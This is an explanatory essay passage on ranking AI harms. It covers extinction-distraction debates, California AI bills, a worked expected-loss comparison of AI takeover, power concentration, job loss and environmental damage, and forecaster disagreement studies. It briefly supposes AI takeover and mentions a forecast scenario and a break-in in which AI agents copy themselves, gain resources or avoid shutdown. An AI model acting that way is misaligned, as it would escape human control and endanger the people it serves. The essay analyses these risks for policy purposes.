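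Both kinds of worry have also grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

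These polls can't rule out that attention to extinction modestly distracts people from other harms. Pew asked its question before the September warnings, and the polls taken afterwards used different wording, so Pew's 71% shouldn't be compared with the 65% in the October poll. A better test would be to ask the same people, before and after a wave of warnings, to choose the one AI problem the government should tackle first.

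Warnings about extinction may also draw less attention away from other harms than critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more readily. The study predates the 2026 hacks and resignations, which may have made extinction easier to imagine.

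### News coverage

No one seems to have published a count of how many stories about jobs, data centres and extinction appeared before and after the warnings of September 2026. Mollick's complaint that extinction is taking all the attention is therefore an informed impression.

Anyone who makes such a count should report both the number of stories about a harm and their share of all AI coverage. Suppose an outlet runs 100 stories about AI in a month, 40 of them about jobs. After the warnings it runs 200 a month, 50 of them about jobs. The fall in share from 40% to 25% could suggest distraction, even though the outlet now runs ten more stories about jobs than before.

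An older analysis, from the end of 2023, covered the months after that spring's warnings about extinction. Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and most of the best-known critics of present harms had stayed level or increased. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The analysis tried to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally, and mostly found that the effect of the former was too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about copyright were an exception, falling somewhat as interest in extinction rose. But ChatGPT had just made millions of people curious about AI, and a simple statistical model can't fully remove that influence. Searches and follower counts are also only rough measures of newspaper coverage.

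### Grants and staff

The same 2023 analysis covered grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, Ford gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Grants can take many months to arrange, so these decisions may partly reflect earlier priorities. But in October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and subjects such as democracy, education and labour.

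Money for AI safety has grown much faster, but that doesn't show where it would otherwise have gone. A donor who moves from malaria to alignment takes nothing from campaigns against biased software. Among donors of this kind, concern about AI extinction may have drawn money away from bednets more than from work on other harms from AI.

Britain provides a clearer case of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Those risks include cyberattacks, fraud and chemical weapons, so concern about extinction was at most part of the reason for the change. Still, it shows how ranking risks can remove a subject from an institution's work even if the public cares about it as much as ever.

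### Bills and vetoes

Swoboda and colleagues find little support in legislation for the distraction claim. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. President Trump, who wanted fewer rules, revoked it in January 2025, removing protections against both present and extreme harms.

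California's next session is a better test because legislators passed bills on several of the harms at once.

| California bill, 2025 | What it would do | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Signed |
| SB 243 | Requires safeguards for companion chatbots, especially for children | Signed |
| SB 7 | Limits employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed |
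| AB 93 | Makes data centres report their water use | Vetoed |

Opposition from employers and technology companies explains the vetoes of the bills on workers and water better than a shortage of attention does. Newsom objected to the burden that SB 7 and AB 93 would put on businesses. Someone who believes the distraction claim could point out that he signed the bill on catastrophic risk, but he also signed one on a present harm to children, and the legislature had passed all four.

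Action on data centres has continued in 2026. By August, New York and Texas had paused permits for large new ones, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in Congress in September. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier published a plan on AI's threat to jobs and the costs of data centres, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*. At least for Sanders, concern about superintelligence has not replaced concern about jobs and data centres.

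These examples are not a full count of bills, and many bills never become law. Attention to extinction is most likely to crowd out other harms where expertise is scarce. A legislature with hundreds of members can work on several AI bills at once, but the handful of officials who understand the technology may have to advise on all of them.

### Have present harms delayed work on extreme ones?

The Noema essay argues that concern about extinction can weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This is hard to accept if attention is limited, as the essay itself says. If a government can pass only a few AI laws a year, a law on facial recognition takes up time that could have gone to a law on dangerous models.

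They could reply that work on present harms also protects people against extreme ones. Better defences against AI-written scams, for example, might help against a manipulative superintelligence. But work on extreme harms can also help with present ones, and they accept that research on manipulative AI would be useful now. Neither kind of work fully replaces the other. Removing biased examples from training data, for instance, does little to stop a model from hiding its goals.

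California may have had such a delay. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, he argued that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. But he had also worried about the cost to California's AI companies, and that concern may have mattered more.

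A British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and there is little sign that its advice slowed the government's work on extreme risks.

Economic ambition seems to have delayed that work more than concern about present harms has. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, most of the discussions of risk were about extreme dangers. By the Paris summit in February 2025, investment had become a main theme, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

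## A full ranking worked through for three decision-makers

The example below uses one set of inputs to rank four harms for three decision-makers. A US government risk office looks five years ahead and counts losses to Americans in dollars. A charity counts deaths up to 2100 among people alive now, anywhere in the world. A foundation counts harm to every future generation, so it mainly wants to know which harms could be permanent.

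### The inputs

The figures are illustrative. They are based on published estimates where these exist and are guesses elsewhere. Each probability has a low, middle and high value.

| Input | AI takeover | Power concentration | Job loss and gradual disempowerment | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 0.001% / 0.02% / 10% | 0.05% / 0.5% / 2% | 2% / 10% / 40% | 80% / 90% / 100% |
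| Chance this century | 1% / 5% / 40% | 2.5% / 8% / 20% | 10% / 40% / 80% | 80% / 90% / 100% |
| Loss to Americans within five years, if it happens | $1,700 trillion | $20 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $65 billion |
| Deaths worldwide, if it happens | 4.1 billion | 50 million | 3 million | 1.8 million |
| Chance that it becomes permanent | 100% | 20% | 7.5% | 0.001% |
| Share of the future's value lost if permanent | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

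For takeover this century, the table uses Carlsmith's first estimate of 5% and his range of 1% to 40%, although he looked only as far as 2070. If, as in earlier examples, half of all takeovers kill everyone, the middle five-year figure implies a 0.01% chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, assuming slow progress, gave a 0.08% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, but their forecast also covers misuse and disasters that most people survive. The high five-year figure follows from Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

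The 8% for power concentration comes from the earlier probability tree, in which a fifth of seizures led to permanent world rule. Applying that fraction to the low figure of 2.5% gives a 0.5% chance of permanent rule, which matches Caplan's guess for a century. The other chances in this column are invented. If a seizure killed 50 million people worldwide, about 2 million would be American, going by population. American agencies commonly value each death at $10 million, so the loss would be $20 trillion.

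A job crisis here means that 100 million people lose their jobs, ten million of them in the United States. Going by the earlier mortality figures, about 3 million people would die worldwide over two decades. Within five years, the United States might lose 60,000 lives and a year's pay of $60,000 for each worker who lost a job, or $1.2 trillion counting both the deaths and the pay. The 7.5% is the made-up probability from earlier that people permanently lose control of their institutions.

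For environmental damage, the worldwide figure covers twenty years of data-centre pollution at the 2030 level. The American figure covers only about 6,500 deaths from air pollution, because most deaths from warming come later. Both figures include data centres that don't run AI, so they overstate AI's share of the damage.

### The three rankings

Each reader multiplies the chance of a harm by the loss it cares about. For the job crisis, the middle figures give:

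```
Government:  10% × $1.2 trillion    =  $120 billion
Charity:     40% × 3 million deaths =  1.2 million deaths
Foundation:  40% × 7.5% × 50%       =  1.5% of the future's value
```

The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Harm | Government: expected loss | Charity: expected deaths | Foundation: share of the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | $340 billion (1st) | 205 million (1st) | 5% (1st) |
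| Power concentration | $100 billion (3rd) | 4 million (2nd) | 0.8% (3rd) |
| Job loss and gradual disempowerment | $120 billion (2nd) | 1.2 million (4th) | 1.5% (2nd) |
| Environmental damage | $59 billion (4th) | 1.6 million (3rd) | 0.0009% (4th) |

All three decision-makers rank AI takeover first and power concentration above environmental damage. They differ most on job loss. The government ranks job loss second because it counts lost pay, and the foundation does so because a job crisis could end in gradual disempowerment. The charity counts neither, so it ranks job loss last.

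Some of the gaps are too small to rely on. Power concentration would pass job loss in the government's ranking if its five-year chance were 0.7% instead of 0.5%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. The charity's figures for environmental damage and job loss are also close. The charity counts only people alive now, so its environmental figure leaves out victims of warming who haven't been born yet. It still includes many deaths late this century, because heat kills mainly old people, and someone who will be 75 in 2095 is already about six.

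The environmental figures leave out explosive economic growth. If AI doubled the world's fossil-fuel emissions for twenty years, Bressler's estimate of deaths per tonne would imply about 170 million deaths. A 5% chance of that would add 8.6 million expected deaths and raise environmental damage to second place in the charity's ranking.

These rankings are by size, and the largest risk may not be the best one to fund next. The foundation's estimates make takeover about six times as large a risk as power concentration, but MacAskill guessed that AI safety gets at least 10 times as much money and labour as work on power concentration. If the two are equally tractable, the foundation should give its next dollar to power concentration, even though it considers misalignment the bigger danger.

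### How unlikely takeover would have to be

The break-even point is the chance of takeover at which takeover and another harm have the same expected loss. It equals the expected loss from the other harm divided by the loss if a takeover happens. For the charity, the break-even point with power concentration is 4 million divided by 4.1 billion, or about 0.1%.

| Harm that passes takeover | Government, over five years | Charity, this century | Foundation, this century |
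|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | below 0.006% | below 0.1% | below 0.8% |
| Job loss and gradual disempowerment | below 0.007% | below 0.03% | below 1.5% |
| Environmental damage | below 0.003% | below 0.04% | below 0.0009% |
| Middle estimate for takeover, for comparison | 0.02% | 5% | 5% |

The government's ranking depends heavily on the estimated chance of a takeover within five years. The middle estimate is only about three times the 1 in 14,000 chance at which takeover and job loss would rank equally, so an official who thinks the chance is lower than that should rank job loss first. At the low estimate of 0.001%, takeover ranks last.

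Takeover's first place in the charity's ranking is much more secure. Even the low estimate for takeover gives 41 million expected deaths, more than the high estimate for any other harm in the table. But this charity counts only deaths. If it also treated a life under permanent tyranny, AI rule or gradual disempowerment as half lost, takeover would count for about 308 million lives, job loss and gradual disempowerment for about 124 million, and power concentration for about 70 million. The order would then match the foundation's, and the break-even point would rise to about 2%.

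The foundation's ranking depends heavily on the value of an AI civilisation. The table gives it a value of zero. If it would be 90% as good as a human one, takeover drops to third place and would return to first only if its probability reached 15%. Thorstad's argument that the future may be short would not change the foundation's order much, because a short future would shrink all the permanent losses together.

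### What people disagree about

If two people's rankings differ, it helps to know whether they disagree about facts, predictions or values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied this question by using language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI's risks. They covered episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, and added premises that a speaker seemed to assume but didn't state. Two people checked 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

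Koçak and colleagues then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for claims that could not both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were settled. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and only 11% concerned value judgements. On jobs, 48% concerned forecasts, 38% concerned causes and only 7% concerned value judgements.

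Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually, and he expects good AI systems to limit the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure. They disagree about the probability of takeover, and particularly about whether humans would recover control after the first serious accident.

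Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will be all right without new policies. They also disagree about values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for the people it hurts. Someone who agrees with Dalio could accept the charity's figure of 1.2 million deaths and still object to putting jobs last.

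The study is good evidence that better forecasts would narrow many disputes about individual harms, but weaker evidence about rankings. Its optimists and pessimists argued about whether one harm would happen and did not have to rank extinction against unemployment. The charity and the foundation use the same probabilities but order the last three harms differently, only because they value different things. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and the study did not make the same comparison for power concentration or environmental damage.

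### What would change the forecasters' minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to get people who disagreed about extinction risk to work out why they disagreed. In April and May 2023, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

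The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a takeover that left most people alive. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several people said they changed their forecasts because of events outside the project, such as governments' response to GPT-4.

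Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness is common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, only about 34% reported that beliefs had changed.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. The table gives median answers for some of the most important.

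| Event by 2030 | Whose forecasts | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Researchers solve alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| Major powers go to war | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
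| AI causes two disasters, the later one deadlier | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before giving much weight to theory. The concerned group cared more about progress on alignment. Faster economic growth by 2030 made no difference to the median forecaster in either group, though people often discuss it as a sign of danger.

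Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer to the METR question, one of the best they found, would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups also disagreed about the longer term. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The roughly 170-fold gap between 0.12% and 20% need not change every ranking. If half of takeovers end in extinction, the sceptics' 0.12% chance of extinction implies a takeover chance of about 0.24%, and probably more, since they thought killing everyone would be hard. That is above the charity's break-even point of 0.1%, so a sceptic and a worried researcher could both advise the charity to put misalignment first.

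They would advise the foundation differently, because a 0.24% chance of takeover puts it third, behind gradual disempowerment and power concentration. If METR found the dangerous abilities in the table, the sceptics' forecast of 1% would imply a takeover chance of about 2%, which would put misalignment first for the foundation too. The Hugging Face break-in meets at most part of that condition, because it didn't show that the agents would have resisted being shut down.

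A sceptical foundation also has a reason to look beyond 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics expected the danger to come later, and someone who counts future generations can't dismiss it just because it is distant.

Past accuracy doesn't yet show whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament against what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall.

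### Faults to look for in a ranking

Some rankings compare the worst case of one harm with the typical case of another. Their evidence is usually a story about billions of deaths for one harm and last year's statistics for the other. Comparing extinction with today's 19% employment gap among young workers is unfair, and so is comparing the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody, with a doubling of the world's emissions.

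Percentages quoted without dates often cover different time spans. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, while Carlsmith's original 5% covered almost half a century. If Hubinger's risk stayed the same every decade, it would come to about 55% over 75 years. Comparing the two figures without converting them to the same time span makes the two men's estimates seem much closer than they are.

The word "catastrophic" needs a numerical definition, and one that joins two thresholds with "or" deserves suspicion, such as the million deaths or $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used. Small changes in definition also matter. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe but a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity. Either figure could appear in a headline as their estimate of an AI catastrophe.

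A ranking may count the same pathway twice if it fits under two headings, as some pathways do in the Delphi study. The inputs above have a similar problem, because a job crisis could help a dictator take power. If a quarter of the seizures of power began that way, 2 of the 8 percentage points would also belong under job loss. A reader who wants to add the risks together needs to decide first which heading gets those cases.

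A precise number can rest on a single guess. Readers can check for this by tracing each figure to its source and seeing whether the source is only another estimate with no range. The 8% figure for power concentration, for example, comes from one invented probability tree, so the 4 million expected deaths based on it are no more reliable than that tree.

Even an expert's probability doesn't necessarily show how little the expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Someone who has seen the three known sides might reasonably estimate it at one in three, but that figure alone doesn't show that half the die is unknown. Similarly, a 25% chance of extinction could be based on a lot of evidence for and against,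 or on almost none.

Lohn recommends that officials also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He admits the answers would be guesses too. They would still help a government decide whether to act now or pay for more research first.

Finally, a ranking may suit its author. The warning sign is that the author would profit if readers accepted the ranking and names no evidence that would change it. Zuckerberg ranks corporate control of AI first and offers Meta's widely distributed AI as the remedy. An alignment researcher who ranks misalignment first and asks for grants deserves the same scrutiny.

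An interest in the outcome is a reason to check the inputs, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study, whose experts rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors. The bank reviewed the study's design, but the researchers report that it did not influence the results. They published their data, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the analysis.
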